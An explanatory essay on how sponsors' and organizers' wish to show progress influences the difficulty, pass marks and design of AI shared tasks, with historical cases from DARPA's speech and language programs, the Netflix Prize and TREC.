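# How pressure to show progress shapes the difficulty of shared AI challenges

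## What a shared challenge is and who decides how hard it is

A shared challenge, or shared task, gives several research groups the same task, data set and scoring rule so they can compare their results. Much of artificial intelligence research relies on shared tasks, and the oldest go back to the 1980s. In *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) counted 67 at just three language-processing conferences in 2020. The organizer, the person or body that designs and runs the challenge, decides how hard it is. Sponsors often pay for the challenge or for the research it measures, and they like to see progress.

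The choice of difficulty affects more than rankings. DARPA, the US military's research agency, came to judge the language research it paid for by scores on common tests. The Loebner Prize offered money for a chatbot that judges would mistake for a person. AI companies now set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. In each case, the people who set the standard may have chosen a level that would distinguish between systems, or one that would make the results look good.

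### The basic terms

Parra Escartín and colleagues note that researchers in different areas call the same kind of event a challenge, a benchmark or an evaluation campaign. Some distinctions between these terms are still worth keeping.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, is a clear example of a shared task. Every two years since 1994, its organizers have chosen proteins whose true shapes only they know, and the entrants (the teams or systems that attempt a challenge) have submitted predictions. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, credit CASP with making it possible to show in 2020 how far the program AlphaFold had surpassed earlier methods.

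*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as one or more data sets and a metric, which a research community adopts together as its common way of comparing methods. The metric reduces performance to a single number. A benchmark doesn't need an event or a deadline. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A program trains on one part of the collection, and its score is the share of the remaining images that it labels correctly.

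A prize competition is a shared challenge with money attached. In 1714 the British government offered a prize for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea, and John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, eventually won it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 more recent prizes meant to draw research toward a target. Sponsors paid out 12, after a median wait of three years, and left two unawarded; one was partially awarded and three were still running. Such lists are more likely to include famous prizes than forgotten ones, so the true failure rate is probably higher.

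The pass criterion is the result that counts as success. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. That 10% improvement was the pass criterion, and a team reached it in June 2009. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) adds that Netflix never used the winning system. It combined 104 algorithms, and the company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it.

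Difficulty is how unlikely the systems of the day are to succeed, given the content of the task and the conditions. It falls as systems improve, even if the test stays the same. It can also change sharply when only the data change. In the early 1960s, Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, collected handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and tried other groups' reading methods on them. The inventors of one method had reported 78.4% accuracy. Orr and Kang report that its accuracy on the Bell Labs characters was 19.6%. The way Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt the method may explain some of this very large gap.

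### The choices that set difficulty

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) points out that the institution in charge of a benchmark still coordinates which tasks go in, how scoring works and what counts as failure, even when the code and data are public.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital charity pays for a competition to write programs that read handwritten prescriptions. The organizer has to make at least seven choices, and each can make the challenge easier or harder even if no one writes a better program.

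| Choice | An easier version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task | The drug's name, from a list of 50 | Any drug, with dose and instructions |
| Data | Neat forms from the clinic that supplied the practice examples | Hurried notes from clinics new to the entrants |
| Time limit | Overnight | Two seconds per prescription |
| Who judges | One volunteer, who accepts any plausible reading | Two pharmacists, who must agree |
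| Who may enter | Anyone, including large companies | Students with a standard laptop |
| Scoring rule | Credit for each correct word | Credit only for a flawless prescription |
| Pass mark | 85% | 90% |

Who may enter a shared challenge affects both how fair it is and whether anyone succeeds. In the survey that Parra Escartín and colleagues ran in 2017, 81% of 167 respondents agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage in shared tasks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites research finding that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and that the usual benchmark tasks, which require a lot of data, are well suited to what companies build. Letting companies enter therefore makes it more likely that someone will succeed.

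*Good Benchmarks* (2026), an essay on task design, objects to making a medium-hard task harder by leaving the instructions vague or halving the time allowed. When systems narrowly miss a numerical target, it recommends adding a new conceptual challenge instead of tightening the target. It also observes that a task sometimes goes from very hard to very easy once someone fixes a bug in it, which means the bug had caused the low scores.

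Changing only the pass mark can change the result of a challenge. The charity announces that it will call the problem solved when a program reads 90% of the 1,000 test prescriptions correctly. The best entry reads 870, so the charity has to report that nobody passed. If the mark were 85%, the same program would win, and the charity could announce that computers have learned to read doctors' handwriting.

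Suppose instead that the charity keeps the mark at 90% for the first year and lowers it to 85% for the second, when the best entry reads 860 prescriptions correctly. The result changes from a failure to a success, even though the best score has fallen by ten prescriptions. On a test of this size, chance alone moves a score by about a percentage point, so the sensible conclusion is that the programs have not measurably changed. Anyone with the full scores can see this, but people who hear only "failed" and then "passed" will think the programs have improved.

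A pass mark can be based on what the user needs, regardless of how many entrants reach it. A mark of 85% is not dishonest in itself. It may be plenty if a pharmacist checks every reading, but if nobody does, even 90% is far too low.

### Who gains from which result

A shared challenge can be expensive to run. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024) gives the budget of a 2020 contest in running a power grid, which drew 300 participants. The total was about 390,000 euros, including 30,000 for prizes, travel and the conference. A sponsor who has spent that much can point to a high score as evidence that the money did some good. A declared winner is even better for publicity, because it gives the sponsor a name and a date to announce. Low scores are harder to publicize, but the sponsor keeps the prize money if no one wins it, and a funding agency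 can argue that the problem needs more research. Sponsors get some benefits whatever the scores are. Richard and colleagues mention recruitment and brand awareness, and Netflix drew more than 50,000 participants from 186 countries to a prize whose winning entry it never used.

Organizers first need to attract entrants. In *Challenge design roadmap*, a guide for organizers, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) advise choosing a problem that is neither trivial nor too hard, and offering more clues and sample code if few people take part. They also treat publicity for one's company or institution as an ordinary reason to run a challenge. For that purpose, they recommend a simple problem statement and suggest intermediate goals and prizes. Organizers can claim that the challenge advanced the field if scores are high, and they have a reason to hold it again if scores are low, unless the low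 scores drive entrants away.

Sometimes the organizer also sells one of the systems under test. *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a test of mental health chatbots, describes companies that release a new model together with a new evaluation on which that model scores highest. The paper acknowledges that the new model may simply have outgrown the existing tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that designers under pressure for impressive results may, intentionally or not, pick examples that favor particular kinds of system.

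Entrants get papers, jobs and sometimes money from a high score but very little from a low one. In the 2017 survey, 70% of respondents leaned toward reporting positive results over negative ones, and 66% leaned toward tuning their systems to the metric rather than to the practical use. Several said, reasonably, that people enter competitions to do well in them. Respondents disagreed about whether success mattered for future funding. They were volunteers recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages are only a loose guide to the field.

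Commercial entrants have more at stake and more freedom to choose which results they publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025 and found 231 benchmarks in the announcements. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer. A company that chooses which scores to show has no need to make a test easier, since it can leave out the tests on which it did badly. We can't tell from the study how often companies do this, because it covers only the results they announced. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe a loop in which investors move money toward high scorers, which makes high scores worth more. This loop is an assumption in their simulation, not a measurement of the market.

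The press gets a story when someone wins, and a simple one when a machine is compared with people, as in a headline quoted by Orr and Kang: "GPT-4 beats 90% of humans in world's toughest exam". An embarrassing failure can also make a good story, but a rise in score from 71% to 74% does not. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) reviewed claims about machines that beat people at games and concluded that both researchers and outsiders tend to exaggerate such results. Research on news coverage of AI is more mixed. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found industry sources led the coverage and reporters often took their claims at face value, and another, of newspapers in three countries, that found reporting did not necessarily add to the hype.

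### Two explanations and the evidence that separates them

Many people would like a visible success. One explanation of how organizers set difficulty is that, in response, they choose a level at which scores will climb or somebody will win, because they or their sponsors need to show progress. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) finds it plausible that economic and political motives lie behind the overselling of benchmark results. Only the record of particular decisions can confirm this suspicion about motive.

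An organizer with no interest in publicity would still want questions of middling difficulty, because a test that every system passes or every system fails doesn't distinguish between them. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs, and a question separates a pair when one system gets it right and the other gets it wrong. A question that all ten get right or all ten get wrong separates no pairs. A question that only one system gets right separates nine, and a question that five get right separates 25.

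Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a formula. The power of a question to tell systems apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the leading systems, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal and falls away on either side. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the question leaks into training data or as developers tune their systems to it. If c rises while the questions stay the same, d shrinks for the easy ones, and the test heads for saturation, the state in which scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. The organizer then has to add harder questions merely to go on measuring. This is a model and not a finding, but practitioners reason in much the same way. Those interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) named a suitable level of difficulty among the things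 that keep a benchmark informative.

A challenge can measure differences between methods even when scores are high. Escalante and colleagues advise organizers to test a range of existing methods on candidate data sets, and to prefer data sets on which the best method makes few errors and the gap between the best and worst methods is wide. A winning score of 97% therefore doesn't show that the test was easy if the other entrants' scores are spread out below it.

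The two explanations often predict the same change, so choosing between them depends on the circumstances in which it was made. If every entrant fails and the organizer makes the task easier, the change restores a useful measurement and also produces a success to announce. If every entrant passes and the organizer makes the task harder, the change again restores the measurement, and it gives sponsors a new set of scores that can rise.

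| Evidence | Suggests pressure to show progress | Suggests the need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change | The sponsor, or an entrant who stood to win | Technical staff who could no longer rank the entrants |
| When | After a disappointing result, or just before a budget decision or product launch | On a schedule fixed in advance, or once scores had bunched together |
| Direction | Easier, although the test already separated the entrants | Easier if all had failed, harder if all had passed |
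| Comparability | Old and new results side by side, with nothing to link them | Old systems run on the new test, or new systems on the old one |

To compare scores from two versions of a test, someone must run an old program on the new version, which we can call a bridging run. If the charity replaces its hurried notes with neat forms and scores go up, nobody can tell whether the programs improved until someone runs last year's program on the neat forms. Baack and colleagues note that benchmarks which change their questions over time need such repeat runs, and count them as a cost. A missing bridging run may therefore reflect only a small budget. Who asked for the change is not conclusive either, since a sponsor can have a good technical reason for wanting a harder test.

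A change to the pass mark alone is easier to interpret. If the organizer publishes full scores, moving the mark doesn't help tell systems apart, because a program that reads 870 prescriptions still beats one that reads 860. The remaining reasons to move it are a change in what users require or a wish for a different headline. If a contest reports only pass or fail, the pass mark is the whole measurement, and lowering it after a run of failures could be meant either to tell systems apart or to get a different headline.

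## Why funding agencies wanted scores that rise each year

Before DARPA tested language systems regularly, a good demonstration could be enough to show progress. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. The senior ones remembered a small community funded by what one of them called "patient money", DARPA funding with no deliverables and no statement of work. Researchers showed each other "toy" systems, which impressed people if no machine had done the same thing before. Everybody knew everybody, so reputation partly served the purpose that scores serve now.

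Sponsors outside that circle found it harder to tell good work from bad. By the mid-1980s many American research managers doubted that language research would ever produce useful results, and DARPA answered those doubts with regular tests.

### Pierce's criticism and the funding gap

The best-known doubter was John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. He had supervised the team that built the first transistor, so researchers could not easily dismiss him as hostile to new technology. In 1966 he chaired a committee that reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee found the translations poor, thought the science of language should come before the engineering, and advised spending on "important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, recounts that funders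 understood what the report implied, and that US funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years.

Pierce was blunter about speech recognition in a letter he published in 1969. He wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything certain from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added that nobody attracts carelessly given money by offering to make soap 10% cheaper. If sponsors fund glamorous projects and ignore modest gains that they could check, researchers will propose glamorous projects. Pierce thought the glamour blinded researchers as much as sponsors.

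Funding for speech research didn't stop right after Pierce's letter. Liberman describes a DARPA project, begun in 1972, that tried to make machines understand speech almost as well as a native speaker. It got a reputation as a failure, and DARPA ended it in 1975. According to Liberman, the US then funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986. Pierce's letter may have contributed to this gap, but it came six years earlier, and the failed project looks like the more immediate cause.

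The gap may also have been less complete than that. *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006), a set of slides from the agency, includes a timeline of spoken-language programs that begins in 1983.

### The pyramid of declared successes

Other parts of AI had plenty of money in the late 1970s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how researchers in computational linguistics kept their funding. When a grant ran out, they declared its problems solved and promised to attack more ambitious ones in the next proposal. Church and Hestness call this a pyramid system, and say that it worked during the boom and eventually led to a bust.

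When Church began work on part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on), people told him that the field had solved it, along with every other problem in syntax. They advised him to work on pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean in context, because nobody had declared success there yet. He nervously presented a tagging program anyway, at a 1988 conference where the other papers addressed harder problems. The audience liked the program because it worked and could stand up to a credible evaluation.

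This is one researcher's recollection, and no count of proposals supports it, but there is other evidence of the optimism. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer.

Under the pyramid system, researchers showed progress by promising to do increasingly difficult tasks. There was no pass criterion, so a failed project could end with the same announcement as a successful one. Sponsors had little reason to object, since a declared success justified the money they had already spent. If the task stays the same from year to year, researchers can show progress only by doing it better.

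### How the common task method worked

Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA on loan from the National Security Agency, designed a speech recognition program on that principle. Liberman dates the idea to 1985 and calls the approach the common task method. It worked roughly like this:

1. DARPA consults researchers, fixes the task in detail and publishes a plan for the evaluation before anything else happens.
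2. NIST, the US standards agency, writes a program that scores the results automatically, and publishes that too.
3. Every group receives the same training data and the same practice test. The organizers hold back the data for the real test.
4. Each group runs its system on the withheld data, and NIST scores the output.
5. The groups meet, see the results, and explain their methods to DARPA and to one another.
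6. After some months they do it again on fresh data, and the new scores join the old ones on a chart.
7. If the errors have fallen, the program manager has a case for more money.

NIST was supposed to be neutral because it had no system competing. In 1985, when the agency was still called the National Bureau of Standards, its researcher David Pallett wrote that no test could fully characterize a speech recognizer, but that documented tests on widely available recordings would provide useful benchmarks and limited power to predict performance.

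Speech tests usually count the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose a caller says "book a flight to Boston on Monday" and the system writes "book flight to Austin on Monday". The system dropped "a" and replaced "Boston" with "Austin", so the word error rate is 2/7, or 29%. The two errors count equally, although only the second would send the caller to the wrong city.

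Researchers resented the tests at first, and Liberman quotes the complaint that it was like being in first grade again. But NIST's automatic scoring program was public, so anyone could run it at home on the practice data. To people's surprise, those who had objected to two tests a year began running their own every hour, keeping the changes that lowered the error rate and discarding the rest.

Most of these changes were tiny, and they added up. Liberman's general experience is that errors fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. One way to write this is

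E(t) = a + (E(0) − a) × (1 − r)^t

where E(t) is the error rate after t years, a is the floor and r is the yearly rate of improvement. If errors start at 40%, the floor is 10% and r is 0.1, the first year takes the error rate down to 37%. The tenth takes it from 21.6% to 20.5%. The researchers may be working as hard as ever, but their sponsor sees a line that is going flat. This has happened with real data: word error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, stalled at 20–30% around the year 2000.

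The line on the chart matters because a program manager is spending other people's money. Church and Hestness compare funding agencies to real estate agents, who bring buyers and sellers together without owning the house. DARPA's sellers are researchers, and its buyers are in the Department of Defense. The buyers had their own objection to Wayne's plan, borrowed from Pierce, that you can't turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Church and Hestness include a chart of thirty years of speech recognition results and remark that such plots help sell a research program to potential sponsors. Anyone can see that a line is going down, even though few people in the Pentagon could judge a new method of modeling speech sounds.

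Wayne probably did not do all this alone. He managed programs at DARPA from 1988 to 1992 and from 2001 to 2005, according to the contributor notes in AI Magazine (2020), which doesn't fit neatly with an idea from 1985. A talk abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2011) dates the common tasks from 1987. Some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed also credited another manager, Allen Sears, and Olive's timeline lists Sears both before and after Wayne. The motive is less uncertain than the dates, since the abstract describes the tests as originally "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

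### From yearly scores to yearly targets

George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a research program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* says the agency still uses them to assess every proposal. The last question is "What are the mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success?"

A researcher who has answered that question can't easily do what the pyramid system allowed, because the exam is written down before the money arrives. But the researchers and engineers who propose the exam will also have to take it or explain the results, so they have an obvious reason to choose one they can pass. Another question on the list, "Who cares?", counters this a little, since an exam that is easy and useless would be hard to defend. Competition for funding also encourages harder exams, because a promise to halve the error rate is more likely to be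 funded than a promise to cut it by a tenth.

The promises in DARPA's language programs look ambitious. In his 2002 speech *Human Language Technology*, Wayne put word error rates for conversations at 25–50% and announced EARS, a program that aimed to cut them to 5–10% within five years in English, Chinese and Arabic. A fivefold reduction in five years requires errors to fall by an average of more than a quarter each year.

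In slides presenting GALE, a program for translating and summarizing foreign news and conversation, Olive put the accuracy of machine translation from text at 55% and promised 75% the next year and 95% in five years. A chart headed "Minimum Targets" lists the score the program had to reach each year to pass. A chart of falling errors can show progress without such targets. If accuracy rose from 55% to 70% in a year, that chart would show excellent progress even though the program had missed its 75% target.

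One of the researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues connected this style of management with Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and also launched its races for driverless vehicles. The researcher said that earlier grants had paid for crazy ideas that might turn into a breakthrough, but that under Tether the message every year was "show me the metrics". This is one person's memory, and regular testing began before Tether. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) already describes periodic evaluations as part of the routine. Under Tether, a group's funding may have come to depend more on the numbers.

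The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good. Some missed the earlier willingness to take risks. They complained that ideas that didn't score well immediately got no money, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Many others were glad of the change. One said that comparing results on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas" and helped the field advance. Others argued that without measurement, researchers would have held on to techniques that seemed elegant but performed badly.

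Both groups could be right, since a yearly test can end work on bad ideas and also on good ones that develop slowly. A method that needs eight years to overtake its rivals looks like a failure in year two. The interviewers chose people for variety and asked them to recommend others, so we can't tell from the study how common either view is in the field.

### Godfrey's gap

A falling error rate on a test is useful to a sponsor only if errors also fall on the sponsor's own problem. According to Church and Hestness, the speech researcher Jack Godfrey observed that systems did much better in standard academic contests than on the real tasks that government and industry cared about. They call this difference Godfrey's gap. He made the remark in private, and they give no figures for the gap, but they explain why we should expect it.

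Training and test data usually come from one collection, as with the MNIST digits, so they are as alike as they can be. Real users later bring material that nobody had when the system was trained, perhaps because it was private or didn't exist yet. The news changes, and children invent new ways of writing to each other. Church and Hestness compare the standard assumption that training and test data are alike to a student asking what will be on the exam. The question is natural enough, but answering it would keep the exam from fairly testing whether the student knows the subject.

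*The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes more exactly what a score can support. The average error on a test set is a good estimate of the error on new examples if nobody used the test examples to build the system, if the examples are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. The estimate applies only to new examples from that same source. In these terms, Godfrey's gap is

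gap = R(use) − R(test)

where R(test) is the expected error on data like the test and R(use) is the expected error on the sponsor's data. Suppose a system gets 10% of words wrong when people read aloud in a quiet office, and 30% wrong on military radio. The gap is 20 percentage points. Testing on ten times as many office recordings would pin down the 10% very precisely and tell the sponsor nothing about the radio.

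DARPA's early speech tests were quite unlike battlefield use. In 1991 Wayne listed two collections of recordings, one of people reading queries and commands aloud and the other of people asking a simulated computer system about airline flights. Both were sensible places to start, but a falling error rate on either was weak evidence that a system would work on intercepted telephone calls.

A system can also be more useful than its score suggests. Olive's slides put translation from text at only 55% accuracy, but they also describe a US military command that used such systems in 2005 to process 5,000 Arabic documents a week and sent 300 of them to human translators. The rough translations were apparently good enough to decide which documents needed a better one. The slides are partly a sales pitch, so the figures probably show the system at its best, but sorting documents is a real task that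 the accuracy score doesn't measure.

Sponsors knew about the problem. Church and Hestness mention that funding agencies began encouraging work on moving systems from one kind of material to another, and on "surprise languages" that researchers could not prepare for. GALE also changed how it scored translation. The usual measure, BLEU, automatically compares a machine's output with translations by people. Olive called it a great tool for research but objected that it was insensitive to accuracy and comprehensibility and favored statistical systems. GALE instead had human editors correct the machine's output until it had the right meaning, and the score depended on how many corrections it needed.

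In Olive's worked example, a sentence about an assassination needed 11 corrections in 33 words, which made it 67% accurate. The machine translation garbled the name of the group responsible and turned the city of Baquba into "the city of penalty". A sponsor who only wanted rising scores could have kept BLEU, which was cheaper.

### Restraint and the choice of measurable tasks

The tests did restrain exaggeration, at least about what they measured. A group could no longer declare speech recognition solved when NIST had just found that its system got a third of the words wrong. Liberman judges that the field has mostly avoided glamour and deceit since then. However, he has taken part in DARPA's language programs since the mid-1980s, so he is not a neutral witness, and much of the other praise for the method also comes from people who ran it or worked within it.

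Some evidence depends less on their opinion. Liberman counted 34 presentations at a conference on applied language processing in 1983, and none used a published data set or a formal measure. At the field's main conference in 2010, all 274 did. These were different conferences, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. Groups without DARPA money also chose to take the tests. Wayne thanked AT&T for doing so in 1991, and said in 2002 that many unfunded groups took part. They had no grant to renew, so they must have found the comparison useful in itself, or at least good for their reputation.

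The method also changed what people worked on. A program that needs an automatic score every few months needs a task with answers that a computer can check. DARPA tested "message understanding" by having systems read texts and fill in a database form, using naval messages in 1989 and news reports in 1991. Filling in a form takes some understanding, but a system can do it well and still miss most of what a human reader would notice. In machine translation, where DARPA's work was just starting in 1991, the agency was choosing the problem and the way to measure it at the same time. Wayne described developing evaluation methods as an important part of that work's first phase.

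Researchers were making similar choices. Church and Hestness openly describe the 1990s revival of data-driven methods as a "pragmatic pivot toward simpler more solvable tasks", such as tagging. The field had been struggling with problems that were too hard, data had become plentiful, and they thought it better to do something simple than nothing.

The field lowered the bar partly to have something to show. But nearly every system failed on the harder problems, so a test of them would have separated very few systems. Tagging was easier but still far from solved. One researcher in the interview study remembered people working to improve tagging scores for about 20 years. Both the wish for visible success and the need for a test that could tell systems apart would therefore have led to an easier task.

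A measurable task can also be hard. Conversational telephone speech was as measurable as read commands and much harder to recognize. A program manager who has to show progress on a chart benefits most from a task that today's systems do badly and next year's will do somewhat better. Someone who only wanted to compare systems would choose a similar task. Choosing tasks this way excludes any problem, however important, on which nobody expects progress before the next budget.

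Some of the resulting harm was to the research itself. Church and Hestness warn that evaluation can decay into "mindless metrics", with journals and conferences accepting papers for their numbers and with little regard for why a method works. One interviewee in the study by Gururaja and colleagues described the typical paper's immediate goal as gaining another 2% and the boldface entry in the results table. Nearly all the interviewees found benchmarks increasingly insufficient, though many still thought them necessary. Church and Hestness still prefer the present to the years before testing, when the most senior person's opinion tended to settle an argument.

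The pressure to show rising scores is strongest when a test leaves little room for improvement, because the obvious remedy is a harder test, which makes scores worse. In 1991, Wayne was already planning to replace the read commands with "a more challenging" set of recordings, which meant giving up a task on which his program could keep reporting low error rates.

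## How TREC and the speech tests were made harder as systems improved

How much an organizer loses by keeping an easy test depends on how far the systems have outgrown it. A formula from the theory of school examinations puts numbers on this:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

P is the chance that a system answers a question correctly, a is the system's ability, and d is the question's difficulty on the same scale. When a and d are equal, P is 50%.

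Suppose two systems, with abilities of 0 and 0.5, each answer 200 questions. The last column of the table shows the gap between their scores divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of 200 such questions to another.

| Difficulty of the questions | Weaker system | Stronger system | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard (d = 4) | 1.8% | 2.9% | 0.7 |
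| Middling (d = 0) | 50% | 62% | 2.5 |
| Very easy (d = −4) | 98.2% | 98.9% | 0.6 |

On the middling test the standard error is √(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.62 × 0.38/200), or about 4.9 percentage points, and the gap is 12.2 points. Two equally good systems would differ by that much only about once in 80 tests. They would show gaps like those in the other two rows about half the time, so those gaps are no evidence that one system is better.

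A very hard test would need about 2,200 questions, and a very easy one about 3,600, to separate the two systems as well as 200 questions of medium difficulty do. People have to write all those questions and often read the answers too.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and both systems usually answer the same ones correctly, so the exact figures would differ. If organizers made their tests harder only to keep telling systems apart, we would expect them to do so once scores bunched near the top. We can check this against the records of TREC and the DARPA speech tests.

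### How TREC works

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a yearly test of search systems. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) traces it to 1991, when DARPA asked NIST for a large collection of documents to test the search software from one of its projects. NIST offered to hold a workshop as well, and the first took place in 1992. Voorhees later managed the NIST group that runs TREC.

Search researchers had been testing their methods since the 1960s, but on small collections. The first well-known one had 1,400 documents. Companies that sold search services doubted that the results would hold for their own files, so NIST made the task harder. The first TREC collection was about two gigabytes, compared with a few megabytes for earlier ones, and most groups had to rebuild their systems to handle it.

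A TREC topic is a statement of what somebody wants to know. One from 1994 is about the federal government's role in financing Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Each entrant's system searches the collection and returns a list of documents for each topic, with the most promising first. No one could read a million documents for each of 50 topics, so NIST takes the top 100 from each list and removes the duplicates to form a pool. A human assessor reads everything in the pool and marks each document as relevant or not. The scoring program treats everything outside the pool as not relevant.

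Harman's *Overview of the Fourth Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-4)* reports that in 1993 the entrants' lists could have produced 4,000 documents per topic, but they overlapped so much that the assessors had only 1,106 to read on average. They judged 210 of these relevant.

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returned. The most common single score, mean average precision, combines the two. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first relevant document and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision for that topic is 0.75. The scoring program then averages these values over all topics.

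The pool inevitably misses some relevant documents. NIST had assessors read the second hundred documents on each list from 1994, and they found a median of 30 more relevant documents per topic. Harman considered this acceptable for comparing systems. But the topics with the most relevant documents tended to have the most missing ones, and NIST began to prefer topics with fewer relevant documents.

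### Why the topics shrank

TREC's main task for its first eight years was the ad hoc task, in which systems search a known collection for documents on new topics. The topics changed a great deal in the first four years.

| Year | Average words per topic | Average relevant documents found per topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 149 | 277 |
| 1993 | 178 | 210 |
| 1994 | 119 | 146 |
| 1995 | 16 | 115 |

NIST reduced the number of relevant documents, which was one of two separate decisions that made the TREC task harder. It did this so that the judging pools would miss fewer relevant documents, not because scores were high. For 1995, it started with about 150 candidate topics and dropped those that were ambiguous or for which a trial search found too many relevant documents.

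After the 1994 test, the entrants asked for the other change, complaining that the topics were still much longer than anything people type into a real search system. NIST cut each topic to a single description. It also stopped letting assessors expand their topics after seeing what a search had found, because that had tuned the topics to the collection. Together, these changes had a greater effect than NIST had intended. A typical 1995 topic was a one-sentence question about the prospects of Quebec's separatists, with no explanation of what would count as a relevant document.

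Scores fell sharply in 1995. Harman compared four groups that had done well in both years. City University in London, which used much the same method each time, scored 36% lower. The University of Massachusetts scored 34% lower, although its new method beat its old one by almost 5% on the 1995 topics. Cornell University scored 14% lower despite greatly improving its system. Groups whose staff wrote the search queries by hand also did much worse, so the short topics were hard for people too.

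TREC's official goals include moving technology into products by "demonstrating substantial improvements in retrieval methodologies on real-world problems". A harder test could still serve this goal even though scores dropped by a third, because a request of 119 words did not much resemble a real-world problem, and better results on it would not have impressed a company whose customers typed three words. Low scores also harmed the entrants less than they might have, since TREC did not let them advertise their results.

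Some of the difficulty was accidental. TREC's other main task was routing, in which the topics stay the same and new documents arrive, as they do at a news clipping service. NIST had trouble getting new documents for 1995, so it chose topics to suit what it could find, which included a lot of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of regulations. These documents were long and systems had always done badly on them, so the task became harder.

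### Running old systems on new topics

TREC's official search scores fell in 1995, but as Voorhees points out, the scores can't measure progress from one year to the next, because the topics and documents change every time.

The evidence of progress comes from the developers of SMART, Cornell's search system, who kept a frozen copy of the version they entered each year. They ran every version on every year's ad hoc collection, for a total of 64 combinations over eight years. On each collection, the later versions did much better than the early ones, and the latest scored about twice as high as the earliest. Voorhees says in the slides *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology* that effectiveness doubled in the first six years.

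The doubling is probably real, at least for SMART, because neither of two possible objections explains the gains on all the collections. Cornell may have fitted the later versions to the earlier topics, which the developers had years to study. This could explain part of the gain on the 1992 collection, but not the gain on the last one, whose topics were new to every version. The short topics may also have been unfair to the 1992 version, which was built for long ones, but the later versions beat it on long topics too. Voorhees extends the finding to the whole field, arguing that SMART's results rose and fell with everyone else's.

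These bridging runs measured progress and also gave NIST results to announce. Voorhees's slides use the chart as evidence of what TREC achieved, and they quote a study which estimated that every dollar invested in TREC brought researchers at least $3.35 in benefits. NIST clearly wanted to show that the program worked, and because Cornell had kept its old software, NIST could do so without making the topics easier.

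### New tracks and the end of the main task

In 1995 TREC officially added tracks, smaller tasks alongside the main ones. Harman lists five in the first year. An interactive track was added because many groups felt that TREC ignored how people really search, which is by trying one query after another. A filtering track answered complaints about how the routing task was defined. A third track used Spanish newspapers. For the "confusion" track, NIST damaged 10% or 20% of the characters in the documents, much as a bad scanner might. Four groups tried the 10% version and only two tried the 20% version, so an organizer who wanted to compare many systems had little reason to damage the text further.

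The sponsor shared control over the choice of tasks. According to Voorhees, volunteers propose tracks, a program committee chooses among them, and entrants use the conference to help plan the next year's tasks. She also says that tracks made TREC attractive to more groups. The number of entrants rose from 25 in 1992 to 36 in 1995 and 69 in 2000. An organizer whose program grows this way has an incentive to offer new tasks even if the old ones still measure systems well.

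NIST's *A Brief History of TREC* records that routing stopped being a main task in 1998, though part of it survived in the filtering track. The ad hoc task ended in 2000. NIST's *Proceedings 2000* explains that researchers now had enough material to study ordinary search on their own. Eight collections were available, each with its topics and judgments, and NIST preferred to work on tasks that had none.

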